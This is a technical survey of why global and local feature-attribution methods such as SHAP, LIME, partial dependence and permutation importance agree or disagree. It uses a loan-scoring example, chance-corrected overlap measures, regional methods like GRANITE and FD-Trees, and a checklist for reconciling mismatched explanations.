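Corrected for chance, an agreement of two features in three becomes 0.17 with 5 features and 0.65 with 50. The adjusted Rand index, an established measure of how well two groupings of the same items match, is based on the same idea. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) notes that researchers in medical imaging still don't routinely make this correction when measuring how far an attribution overlaps with an expert's annotation.

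Correcting for chance overlap changes how some published results look. *PLEX* (2025), which presents a local explainer for text classifiers, compares its most important words with LIME's. The top word was the same in nearly 80% of sentences. Overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose steadily as the lists grew. The paper interprets this rise as a converging consensus, but overlap has to reach 100% once the lists include every word in the sentence. In a ten-word sentence, two random lists of eight words share 80% of their words on average.

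Krishna and colleagues' own figures need similar care. Their main example used COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants reoffend, and compared the top 5 of only 7 features. Two such lists must share at least three features, and random ones share 71% on average. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were higher than the other measures, as they would be for random rankings. However, rank agreement fell as $k$ increased, which chance can't explain because random rankings average $1/d$ on this measure for any $k$. The explainers apparently agreed more about which feature ranked first than about which features held the lower ranks.

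Some measures have a less obvious chance level. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, compared four global explainers of neural networks that make predictions from databases with several linked tables. They first treated columns with nearly equal scores as ties, which keeps trivial differences from reordering the list. They then gave every column outside the top $k$ the same middling rank and added up the differences in rank. Their similarity score is 1 minus this sum, divided by the sum for two top-$k$ lists with nothing in common. Without ties, the expected score of two random rankings works out at

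$$\frac{k}{d} - \frac{k^2-1}{3d^2}$$

With 100 columns this is about 0.05 for the top 5 and 0.67 for the full list, and even a perfectly reversed ranking scores 0.5 on the full list. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues found that agreement grew with $k$ when the models predicted quantities, but some of that growth comes from how the score is calculated. Their main finding is that the explainers agreed much more when models predicted quantities than when they predicted classes. This comparison is safer because each database supplied one task of each kind, so the number of columns was the same for both.

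Explainers can beat chance by agreeing that most features barely matter, even if they disagree about the rest. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) illustrates the problem, although it compared different models rather than explanations of one model. It used SHAP to rank 47 features for several models of how companies ship goods. Correlations over the full ranking ran from 0.83 to 0.98, largely because every model made little use of most features. The top-five lists had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either) of only 0.44. That is still well above chance, since two lists that share three features score 0.43, while two random lists would share about half a feature on average.

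Removing the easy features, here the inactive ones, can reverse whether local or global explanations score better. In the nonlinear version of the language-model experiment in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, local SHAP values tracked causal importance better than the global average did across all features (0.35 against −0.22). They tracked it worse when only active features were counted (0.08 against 0.37).

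### How well an explainer agrees with itself

The lowest agreement to expect is the level produced by chance, and a rough upper limit is the agreement between two runs of the same explainer, since many explainers rely on random samples. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* proposes measuring agreement between runs by the average Jaccard similarity of the features they select. It also notes that KernelSHAP's standard software examines every combination of features only when there are 11 or fewer features, and samples combinations otherwise.

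In an example Hwang and colleagues give from the German Credit data, one run of SHAP attributed a refusal mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run, on the same model and applicant, ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. Such reversals were uncommon on that dataset, where the usual leading feature kept first place in about 96 to 97% of runs. On the larger set of loan records, it kept first place in only 70% of runs, and the leading feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs. Each run used 100 reference records, a common choice in SHAP's documentation.

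If two runs of a local explainer typically share two of their top three features, a global report that shares two of the three with a local run gives the bank little reason to suspect a conflict. The analyst should therefore rerun the local explainer before comparing it with anything else. Making the explainer more repeatable doesn't necessarily help. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random reference records with a clustered summary of the data, the runs agreed with one another much better but were often further from the explanation based on all the data.

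### Published comparisons

Krishna and colleagues compared six local explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient explainers that score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues credit Neely and colleagues with showing earlier, by rank correlation, that LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other explainers disagree. The newer results also show that how much explainers disagree depends heavily on the data and on which ones are compared.

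Later results are just as mixed. Kim compared four explainers on three datasets and found a rank correlation between SHAP and LIME of 0.92 on a small set of heart patients and −0.47 on a large set of census records. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) also used heart data, and found that KernelSHAP and a method that reads contributions off a decision tree gave the same top ten features in the same order, while LIME's ranking differed.

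Global explainers seem to agree with one another more often. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues found that three of their four usually gave similar rankings. Two of these approximated the Shapley value, and the third blanked out one column at a time, which takes far less computation. All three replaced missing values in the same way, which made agreement more likely. The fourth, which looks for a small set of columns that is sufficient for the predictions, often spread importance differently. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compared the global rankings from its own explainer with those from three versions of SHAP on five datasets, and found average rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.93. The paper notes that this does not establish that the local attributions match. Two explainers could give attributions of opposite sign for every applicant and still produce identical averages of absolute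 values.

Direct comparisons of a global with a local explainer are much rarer. Kim reports rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.90 between SHAP and partial dependence, whereas the correlations between SHAP and LIME were not consistently positive. But partial dependence is global, so comparing rankings presumably requires averaging the SHAP values first. If so, the correlations compare two global summaries, and the SHAP explanation of a single refusal could still look nothing like the partial dependence curves.

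*Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* compares only three individual predictions, one from each dataset, with a global ranking. It lists the five strongest local features for each prediction and their global ranks, which were 1, 2, 4, 7 and 6 for a census record, 1, 4, 10, 9 and 5 for a loan, and 3, 2, 10, 4 and 9 for a mushroom. In each case, three of the five were also in the global top five. This is clearly better than chance for the loan data, which has 20 original features, because two random lists of five would share 1.25 features on average. Three examples are too few to show how often this much overlap occurs.

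### CFIRE: global rules checked against local attributions

The largest direct measurement comes from Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*. They trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 tabular datasets, 700 in total, and built a set of global rules for each network from its local explanations. For each input, they checked whether the rules used the features that the local explanation marked as important.

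CFIRE handles each of the model's classes separately. First, a local explainer produces attributions for every input that the model assigns to that class. The algorithm divides each attribution by the total size of the attributions for that input, and marks a feature as important if its share exceeds 1%. It then finds combinations of features that are important together in at least 1% of these inputs. It keeps only "closed" combinations, meaning those where adding another feature would reduce the number of inputs they fit. This removes redundant combinations without losing information.

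For each remaining combination, the algorithm draws the smallest box that contains the matching inputs, with a lower and an upper limit on every feature in the combination. If the box also contains inputs from other classes, a small decision tree splits it into smaller boxes. A greedy search then picks a few boxes that together cover the class. Each box is a rule, such as "income between €20,000 and €35,000 and at least two late payments".

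Müller and colleagues repeated this with KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. For each held-out input where the rules and the network predicted the same class, they calculated precision, their term for the share of the rule's features that the local explanation marked as important. The table gives the average over 50 networks.

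| Dataset | Features | KernelSHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two classes* | | | | |
| btsc (blood donation) | 4 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| breastw | 9 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| heloc | 23 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| spf | 24 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| breastcancer | 30 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| *Three or more classes* | | | | |
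| iris | 4 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| autouniv | 5 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| abalone | 7 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| diggle | 8 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| wine | 13 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| beans | 16 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| vehicle | 18 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Precision ranges from 0.71 to 0.99 for KernelSHAP, from 0.49 to 0.99 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.31 to 0.93 for LIME. Müller and colleagues write that Integrated Gradients always exceeds 0.7, but their table lists 0.49 for the breastw dataset. LIME averages 0.49 on the seven datasets with two classes and 0.83 on the seven with more.

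These numbers are hard to interpret without a chance level, which the paper does not give. If a rule's features were chosen at random, its expected precision would equal the share of all features that the explainer marks as important. That share can be large because the threshold is only 1%. In the refused application above, even age, which contributes 1 point, has 1.7% of the total, so all five features would count as important and a rule about age alone would get a perfect score. Precision also doesn't penalise omissions, so a rule that uses one important feature and ignores four others still scores 1.

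A more basic limit is that the rules depend on the attributions. CFIRE can only build rules from features that the local explainer has marked as important for a number of inputs, and Müller and colleagues scored each set of rules against the explainer that produced it. Some agreement is therefore built in, which makes the low scores more informative than the high ones. Agreement can still be low because a rule can apply to a new input for which its features are unimportant, and LIME scored only 0.31 on breastcancer. A stricter test would compare the rules built from LIME with SHAP's attributions, or use a surrogate tree built without any attributions.

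One example from the paper suggests that such a test might go badly. For a single network trained on blood-donation records, the rules built from LIME and from Integrated Gradients were about equally accurate but quite different:

| | Rules from LIME | Rules from Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Did not donate | Amount 250 to 4,250 | Recency 0 to 23 and time 2 to 98 |
| Donated | Recency 1 to 4 and amount 1,250 to 8,500 | Amount 4,625 to 8,500 |
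| F1 score | 0.899 | 0.895 |

The F1 score combines how often the rules are right with how much of the data they cover. LIME's rules use recency only to identify donors, and the other set uses it only to identify non-donors. For a network that classifies iris flowers, LIME led to a rule for one species based on petal length and width, while Integrated Gradients led to three separate ranges of sepal width. The F1 scores were further apart here, at 0.886 and 0.835.

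Agreement with the local explanations was also a poor guide to how well the rules imitated the model. On breastw, the rules from LIME had an F1 score of 0.95, although LIME marked only 35% of the features in those rules as important for the given input. On ionosphere, LIME had the lowest agreement of the three explainers but the most accurate rules, with an F1 score of 0.86 against 0.74 for each of the others.

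The choice of local explainer mattered most for whether CFIRE produced usable rules at all. Müller and colleagues counted a network as lost if the rules did no better than chance or left out one of the classes. With KernelSHAP alone, CFIRE lost 95 of the 700 networks, 49 of them on ionosphere, where KernelSHAP's agreement score was a healthy 0.93. It lost 50 with LIME and 26 with Integrated Gradients. When the algorithm built all three sets of rules and kept the one that best matched the network on the data used to build them, it lost only 13. (The paper gives 12 at one point, but its table adds up to 13.)

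No explainer was best throughout. Of the 696 networks that at least one explainer could handle, only 120 had a single explainer that gave the best F1 score, precision, coverage and number of rules, and in about half of those it was KernelSHAP. Having several local explainers to choose from clearly helped, but CFIRE chose between them by checking the rules against the network's own predictions, not by using agreement between the explainers.

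## Why global and local explanations disagree, and where they agree

The published comparisons show that explanations of the same model often differ, but they mostly don't explain why. For three popular explainers (partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance), the differences are largely explained by how each method counts interactions between features. This explanation starts by splitting the model itself into parts.

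### A model as a sum of effects

Functional decomposition writes a model as a constant, plus an effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each pair, each triple and so on:

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

The constant $f_\varnothing$ is the average output. The single-feature effect $f_i$ is the feature's partial dependence curve minus the constant. The interaction $f_{ij}$ is the part of the output that depends on the combination of two features. To calculate it, an analyst fixes both features, averages the output over everyone's values for the other features, and subtracts the constant and the two single-feature effects. Interactions among larger groups are calculated the same way. A model is additive if all its interactions are zero.

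A model with 20 features has over a million possible terms. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) argues that many successful learning algorithms combine only a few features at a time, so a manageable list of terms can describe the whole model. The terms are the global explanation, and their values for one applicant are the local one, so the two agree by construction. This works for single features and pairs, which an analyst can plot, but an interaction among four features is hard to plot. Most explainers instead compress the interactions into one number per feature.

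Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, worked out how three of them do it. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) For one input $x$, the number that each method gives to feature $i$ is

$$\underbrace{f_i(x_i)}_{\text{partial dependence}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x)}{|S|}}_{\text{SHAP}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{S \ni i} f_S(x)}_{\text{permutation}}$$

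where the sums run over every group $S$ that contains feature $i$, including the group of $i$ alone. Partial dependence keeps only the single-feature effect. SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved, and permutation importance counts the whole interaction for every one of them.

The global versions average the squares of these numbers over the data, except for partial dependence, which uses their variance. The SHAP version uses squares instead of the usual absolute values, and the permutation version measures how far the output moves instead of the usual fall in accuracy. Laberge and colleagues made these changes so that one set of formulas could cover all three.

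### Three methods and one interaction

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the model

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3$$

where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the others. Let $x_1 = 1$ mean a long loan, $x_2 = 1$ a permanent job and $x_3 = 1$ a clean payment record. A long loan counts 3 points in favour of someone with a permanent job and 3 points against someone with a temporary one. The average output is zero, the only single-feature effect is $x_3$, and the only interaction is $3x_1x_2$.

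For an applicant at (1, 1, 1), the output is 4. SHAP reveals the features one at a time. If it reveals loan length before the job, loan length changes nothing, because its effects for the two kinds of job cancel out on average. The job then gets all 3 points. In the opposite order, loan length gets all 3. SHAP averages over the orders, so each gets 1.5.

| | Loan length, $x_1$ | Job, $x_2$ | Payment record, $x_3$ |
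|---|---|---|---|
| *The applicant at (1, 1, 1)* | | | |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Permutation | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| *All applicants* | | | |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, squared | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Permutation | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| *Only applicants with a permanent job* | | | |
| All three methods | 9 | 0 | 1 |

Only the SHAP contributions add up to the applicant's score of 4. Partial dependence accounts for 1 point of it, and permutation gives a total of 7 because it counts the interaction twice.

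If the bank bases its report on partial dependence and its refusal letters on SHAP, the report will list payment record as the only feature that matters, while every letter will rank it last. Unlike the problem of the rare feature that matters a lot in a few cases, this mismatch affects every applicant, and no choice of average would remove it.

The methods agree in the last row of the table. Among people with permanent jobs, the model is $3x_1 + x_3$, which has no interaction, so all three methods give 9 to loan length and 1 to payment record. They give 0 to the job because everyone in the group has the same kind.

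Interactions can reverse the sign of a feature's effect. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues explained a sentiment model's output for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024). The word "but" had a negative effect on its own. Its effect became positive when a share of its interactions was added, as in SHAP, because "but" softens "bad" and strengthens "enjoyable".

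### When the methods have to agree

Laberge and colleagues proved that the average squared distance between any two of the three local explanations depends only on the interactions. If the model is additive, the distance is zero. So if two of these methods use the same reference data and disagree about an input, the model must contain interactions.

The model has to be additive over every combination of possible feature values, including combinations that no one in the data has, because all three methods also run the model on those.

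The converse, that interactions always produce disagreement, requires independent features. The distance is then a weighted sum of the variances of the interactions, and every weight is positive, so every interaction adds to the distance. For an interaction among $k$ features, the weights are $1/k$ between partial dependence and SHAP, $(k-1)^2/k$ between SHAP and permutation, and $k$ between partial dependence and permutation. In the loan example, the interaction has a variance of 9, which gives distances of 4.5, 4.5 and 18. For an interaction among five features, the weights are 0.2, 3.2 and 5, so the more features an interaction involves, the closer SHAP comes to partial dependence.

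When features depend on each other, a model can have interactions without any disagreement between its explanations. One example is $f(x) = x_1x_2(x_2 - x_1)$ on data where the second column is an exact copy of the first and the values 0, 1 and 2 are equally common. The output is 0 for every real record because the interaction appears only when the two columns differ. Yet all three methods agree perfectly on effects that cancel in every real record. For a record with the value 1 in both columns, they give 2/3 to the first feature and −2/3 to the second.

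The agreement also depends on using the modified version of permutation importance. If the true outcomes equal the loan model's output plus random noise, ordinary shuffling, measured by squared error, gives scores of 18, 18 and 2 instead of 9, 9 and 1. With independent features and such outcomes, the ordinary score is always exactly double, because the shuffled value adds its own variation. The ranking stays the same, but an analyst comparing raw numbers would see a disagreement even in an additive model.

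The proof doesn't cover other explainers. LIME can differ from SHAP on an additive model because LIME measures a slope near the input. Laberge and colleagues also left out accumulated local effects, an alternative to partial dependence, because the method divides a feature's range into bins and the choice of bins can itself cause disagreement.

### GRANITE: masking, behaviour and interactions

Interactions explain the differences only if both methods simulate missing features in the same way. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, built on Fumagalli and colleagues' framework to cover differences in masking as well. They describe an explainer by three choices:

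- Masking replaces the missing features with a fixed value, with random draws from the data, or with draws that respect correlations.
- Behaviour is what the explainer tries to account for. It can be one output, the variance of the outputs, or the model's loss.
- Interactions can count not at all (a "pure" effect), in equal shares (a "partial" effect) or in full.

| Explainer | Masking | Behaviour | Interactions |
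|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, read at one input | Random draws | One output | Pure |
| SHAP, in its usual form | Random draws | One output | Partial |
| Individual effect curves | Random draws | One output | Full |
| Permutation importance | Random draws | Loss | Full |
| Conditional feature importance | Draws that respect correlations | Loss | Full |
| SAGE, as people compute it | Random draws | Loss | Partial |

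Averaging local explanations of a model's outputs can give a different result from explaining the variance of those outputs directly. In the loan example, averaging the squared SHAP values gives 2.25 for loan length. Applying SHAP's rule to the variance gives 4.5, because the interaction's variance of 9 is split equally between two features. SAGE with squared error also gives 4.5 if the outcomes equal the output plus random noise. Averaging squared SHAP values and applying SHAP's rule to the variance give the same result in an additive model with independent features, so an analyst might not expect them to differ in other models.

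Definition 4 in *GRANITE* restricts the word "disagreement" to explanations of the same behaviour that differ because of masking or the treatment of interactions. Herbinger and colleagues hold that local and global explanations describe fundamentally different aspects of a model, so the two can't disagree in this sense. The restriction is sensible, but it doesn't solve the bank's problem, because a customer who sees the report and the letter will still find them inconsistent.

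The definition applies once both explanations are global or both are local. For example, reading a partial dependence curve at the applicant's value gives a local explanation with pure effects. The bank can then compare it with the applicant's SHAP values, and GRANITE's three theorems describe the result.

**Theorem 1** covers explanations with the same masking and the same behaviour. The difference between them for feature $i$ is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve $i$:

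$$\phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i) = \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 2} (w_1^S - w_2^S)\,\Delta(S)$$

Here $\Delta(S)$ is the pure interaction of the group $S$, and the weight $w^S$ is 0 for pure effects, $1/|S|$ for partial effects and 1 for full effects. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), SHAP and partial dependence differ on loan length by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 1.5$. The result extends Laberge and colleagues' finding to global explanations that share a behaviour and to explanations of groups of features.

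**Theorem 2** links the local level to the global one. If the features are independent, the average squared disagreement between full and pure local effects equals the total gap between full and pure global importance, measured by variance:

$$E\Big[\sum_i \big(\phi_i^{\text{full}}(x) - \phi_i^{\text{pure}}(x)\big)^2\Big] = \sum_i \big(\Phi_i^{\text{full}} - \Phi_i^{\text{pure}}\big)$$

We can check this with the loan model. For every applicant, the full and pure effects differ by 3 in size for loan length and for the job, and are equal for payment record. The left side is therefore 9 + 9 + 0 = 18. The right side depends on the variance of the outputs, which is 10. Masking loan length removes 9 of that variance, so the full importance of loan length is 9. Loan length alone explains none of the variance, so its pure importance is 0. The job has the same two values, and payment record has 1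 for both. The right side is therefore also 9 + 9 + 0 = 18.

An analyst can therefore use a gap between two global rankings to estimate how much the local explanations leave out, without computing any local explanations. This works only if the columns are independent. If the job column were an exact copy of the loan column, the left side would be 72 and the right side 0.

**Theorem 3** covers explanations that differ only in masking. Let $w$ be the ratio between how likely the missing values are given the known ones and how likely they are overall. For a single output, the difference between the two explanations is itself an explanation of the function

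$$\delta(x, S) = E\big[(w_{x_S}(X_{-S}) - 1)\, f(x_S, X_{-S})\big]$$

If the features are independent, $w$ is always 1 and the difference disappears. If they are correlated, the explanations can disagree even for additive models. In an example from *GRANITE*, part of the model is $x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_3$ is +1 or −1 and $x_4$ varies around $x_3$ with a standard deviation of 1. At $x_4 = 1$, the effect of $x_4$ is 2 with random draws and 2.76 with draws that respect the correlation. The second effect is larger because a high $x_4$ makes a high $x_3$ more likely, and that expected increase in $x_3$ is counted as part of $x_4$'s effect.

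Fumagalli and colleagues explained a model with four features, one of which had no influence on the output. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9 and the masking accounted for these correlations, all four features had equally large pure effects, even the one with no influence. The full effects were small because the remaining three features could stand in for any one that was missing.

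### Splitting the data into regions

If interactions cause the disagreement, one remedy is to explain the model separately in regions where the interactions are weak. Several methods find such regions with a decision tree. GRANITE's procedure works as follows:

1. For each feature and each pair of records, put the first record's value into the second record and run the model. These outputs are enough to compute both the pure and the full effects in any region.
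2. Try splitting the data on each feature, at up to about 40 thresholds, and measure the remaining disagreement between the two kinds of effect on each side.
3. Keep the split that leaves the least disagreement, then repeat the search within each side.
4. Stop at a maximum depth, when a region would have fewer than 20 records, or when little disagreement remains. Finally, undo any splits that achieved too little.

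A depth of 1 gives two regions, a depth of 2 gives up to four, and a depth of 3 gives up to eight. In the loan example, one split by type of job reduces the disagreement from 18 to 0.

The best-known case concerns hourly bike rentals. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) plotted the average effect of the hour of the day alongside each record's individual effect curve. Rentals peak at the morning and evening commute on working days but rise to one broad afternoon peak on other days, so the average curve fitted neither kind of day well. Their method, GADGET, searches for splits in the data that bring the individual curves in each region as close as possible to their average. It works with partial dependence, accumulated local effects and plots of SHAP values.

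Laberge and colleagues' method, FD-Trees, looks for the regions where partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance agree best. In their random forest for the bike data, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth and partial dependence gave it no importance, the same pattern as for loan length above. Every FD-Tree they trained on the bike data split on "working day" first. They also proved that GADGET's criterion for partial dependence reduces disagreement among all three explainers, although its designers considered only effect curves.

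GRANITE treats these methods as special cases and adds splits that reduce disagreement over masking. The table shows the disagreement that remained for gradient-boosted trees on the bike data, as a percentage of the disagreement before any split. Herbinger and colleagues found the regions on training data, measured the disagreement on separate test data, and averaged over five runs.

| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
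|---|---|---|---|
| Individual and average effect curves | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Full and pure importance, measured by loss | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Average curves with and without correlations | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Permutation importance with and without correlations | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The first figure bears most directly on global and local explanations. Within up to eight regions, almost all the difference between the average curves and the individual ones disappears. Neural networks and random forests gave nearly the same results, at 3% and 4%.

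Some of this fall would happen with any split, because the outputs vary less in a small region, which shrinks the explanations and the differences between them. Laberge and colleagues found that even randomly chosen splits consistently reduced disagreement. They compared 540 FD-Trees, for 60 models on six datasets, with random trees and with ordinary decision trees that predict the model's output. The ordinary trees shrank the explanations most, but the FD-Trees removed more of the disagreement, which is good evidence that targeting interactions helps. The GRANITE figures compare each depth only with the unsplit data, so they don't show how much of the fall to 4% a random tree would have achieved.

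Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence when they used *Effector*, a software package for effect curves, to measure how much of the variance in a model's outputs an explanation can reproduce. For a neural network trained on the bike data, one global curve per feature reproduced 70.3%, and adding regional curves raised this to 90.2%. Nearly all the gain came from splitting the curve for the hour of the day. Splitting only the "working day" curve would have added 5.5 percentage points, but the package rejected that split because the hour split had already captured the same interaction.

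### What the regions cost

A reader now has to understand several explanations and the conditions under which each applies. Laberge and colleagues accept this extra effort in order to get a faithful account. They also warn that a regional curve can jump at the border between two regions even when the model doesn't.

The number of regions needed depends on the kind of interaction. GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. If the model is $x_1x_2$ and both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, cutting $x_2$ into $K$ equal slices leaves $1/K^2$ of the disagreement. Two slices leave 25%, and ten leave 1%. With three separate pairs of this kind, a single tree for all the features would need 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 regions to reach 1%.

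*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) argues for giving each feature its own tree, which would need only about 60 curves in the same example. A shared tree that splits on working days because the hour has a different effect on those days must also split the curve for humidity, which interacts with nothing. The paper turns the regional curves into a prediction model that adds up one point from each feature's curve, so the global plots and the explanation of a single case can't conflict. On 24 datasets, these models never did worse than purely additive ones, and their accuracy was broadly comparable to that of models with a separate term for each interacting pair. However, this approach replaces the original model, so it doesn't help a bank that has to explain the one it already uses.

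GRANITE can also keep interactions between pairs of features and remove only those among three or more. On the bike data, it then needed only one split, by working day, and plotted the joint effect of hour and temperature separately for working and non-working days.

Memory is another limit, because the method stores one output per feature for every pair of records. With ten features and 1,000 records, that is 10 million numbers. All 17,379 records in the bike data would need about 3 billion numbers, or 24 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. Researchers therefore find the regions from a sample, using 600 records for FD-Trees and 1,000 for GRANITE.

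Disagreement scores also can't reveal when a feature's apparent importance depends on an arbitrary choice of regions. In the loan example, splitting by loan length works exactly as well as splitting by type of job, but the choice determines which feature appears to matter. If the tree splits by loan length, all three methods give 9 to the job and 0 to loan length among people with long loans. A feature that defines a region loses its importance within it, so if a tree splits on postcode, a regional explanation of a refusal could give postcode a contribution of zero. The bank would have to state the region's definition as part of the reason. The same applies to methods such as the one in *Regional Explanations*, which gives each input the global importance of its region.

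### Are the methods trustworthy only when they agree?

Partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance disagree in the loan example, but all three are correct because they measure different things. Long and short loans get the same score on average, so partial dependence gives loan length 0. Replacing an applicant's loan length with its average effect moves the score by 3 points, so permutation importance gives it 9. A bank can use partial dependence to find out whether long loans score better overall, and permutation importance to find out whether the model uses loan length. Laberge and colleagues argue that the three methods are "only trustworthy when they agree", because interactions among many features are inherently hard to interpret, but the loan example suggests that this is too strong.

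Nor is agreement enough. With the duplicated column, the three methods agreed on effects that cancel out in every real record.

The claim is also too broad, because a disagreement about one feature is no reason to distrust the explanation of another that doesn't interact with it. Payment record, for example, gets a 1 in every local explanation, whatever the values of the other two features.

The claim holds up much better as advice for someone who sees only one list of numbers. Nobody could tell from a partial dependence score of 0 that loan length affects every applicant, or from a SHAP value of 1.5 that the sign of the effect depends on the applicant's job. The disagreement between the two numbers reveals the interaction. For this reason, Laberge and colleagues recommend showing all three global rankings together, at least when an analyst doesn't use regions. They also acknowledge that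 their method assumes more agreement is better, while other researchers have used disagreement to detect irregularities in a model or its data.

### What to check when two explanations don't match

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for comparing two local attributions. Analysts first confirm that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then compare their masking and references, then measure the approximation error. They report a real disagreement only if a difference remains after these steps. Comparing a global explanation with a local one requires more checks, because averaging and the choice between explaining predictions and explaining loss can also make them differ.

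1. **The same output.** Both explanations should concern the same version of the model, the same class and the same scale. The scale matters more than it seems to. Suppose a model starts at −4 on the log-odds scale, which many classifiers use internally, and two yes/no features each add 2. The model is additive on that scale. In terms of probability, however, the first feature adds 10 percentage points when the second is absent and 38 when it is present, so an interaction has appeared.

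2. **Averaging.** Plotting everyone's local values shows whether the applicant is simply an unusual case. The bank's original puzzle ends here, because few applicants live in the penalised district.

3. **Interactions.** If the partial dependence curves, read at the applicant's values, differ from the applicant's SHAP values, and both use the same masking and data, the model has interactions. A regional explanation may then reconcile the two. If they match, interactions may still exist among correlated features.

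4. **Correlated features.** The next step is to recompute both explanations with the same masking. If the difference disappears, it came from how the explainers filled in missing values. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that, for perfectly correlated features, the choice of masking can change a SHAP value by an arbitrary factor.

5. **Prediction or loss.** A feature can move the output without improving it. Suppose repayment really depends only on payment record, and the loan model has learned the term $3x_1x_2$ by mistake. Shuffling loan length leaves the average squared error at 9, so its permutation importance is 0. SHAP still gives it 1.5 points, for or against, in every applicant's explanation. In this case, the mismatch has exposed a fault in the model.

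6. **Estimation noise.** The mismatch should be larger than the difference between two runs of the same explainer, which is cheap enough to check at the start. Where an exact method exists, it removes the question. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, ten times on the same input and found no variation at all. The paper also shows why the version of the model matters. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of pairs of models with equivalent predictions differed in at least one of their top three features, so retraining a model can change its explanations even if its decisions stay the same.

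7. **An unfaithful explainer.** If nothing else accounts for the difference, one of the explanations may be wrong about the model. One test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. An explanation that hardly changes can't be describing what the model learned, and Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a method for explaining image models, failed this test. Passing it proves little, though. Researchers have built models that discriminate on real records but behave well on the artificial ones that LIME and KernelSHAP create, so that both explainers make the model look fair. Changing the disputed feature in realistic records would catch this.

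## What agreement between explanations proves

Suppose the bank has worked through these checks, and its report and its refusal letter now give the same top feature. Many people would trust both explanations more because they agree. Researchers sometimes reason this way too. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) keeps an online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, which accompanies the survey *Unifying VXAI* (2025). It lists 19 papers that evaluate explainers by comparing them with one another. Five use SHAP as the standard, and seven assume that high agreement means the explainers are converging on a reliable explanation.

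The argument that agreement shows both explanations are faithful needs three premises, none of which is safe to assume: each explainer is right more often than chance, their errors are independent, and they address the same question. If all three hold, a match is good evidence that both explanations are faithful.

### How much a match is worth

Suppose a refusal depends on five features, one of which truly matters most. Two explainers each name that feature with probability 0.7, and when they are wrong they are equally likely to name any of the other four. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and both name the same wrong feature with probability 4 × 0.075² = 0.0225. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

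$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.0225} = 0.96$$

so agreement has raised the bank's confidence from 70% to 96%.

Now suppose the second explainer copies the first with probability $c$ and works independently otherwise. If each is right with probability $p$ and there are $d$ features, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{cp + (1-c)p^2}{c + (1-c)\left(p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{d-1}\right)}$$

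| How often the second copies the first | How often they agree | An agreed answer is right | If they disagree, the first is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 51% | 96% | 43% |
| A quarter of the time | 63% | 86% | 43% |
| Half the time | 76% | 79% | 43% |
| Always | 100% | 70% | They never disagree |

Two explanation methods that share an assumption will make some of the same mistakes, so they can agree even when both are wrong.

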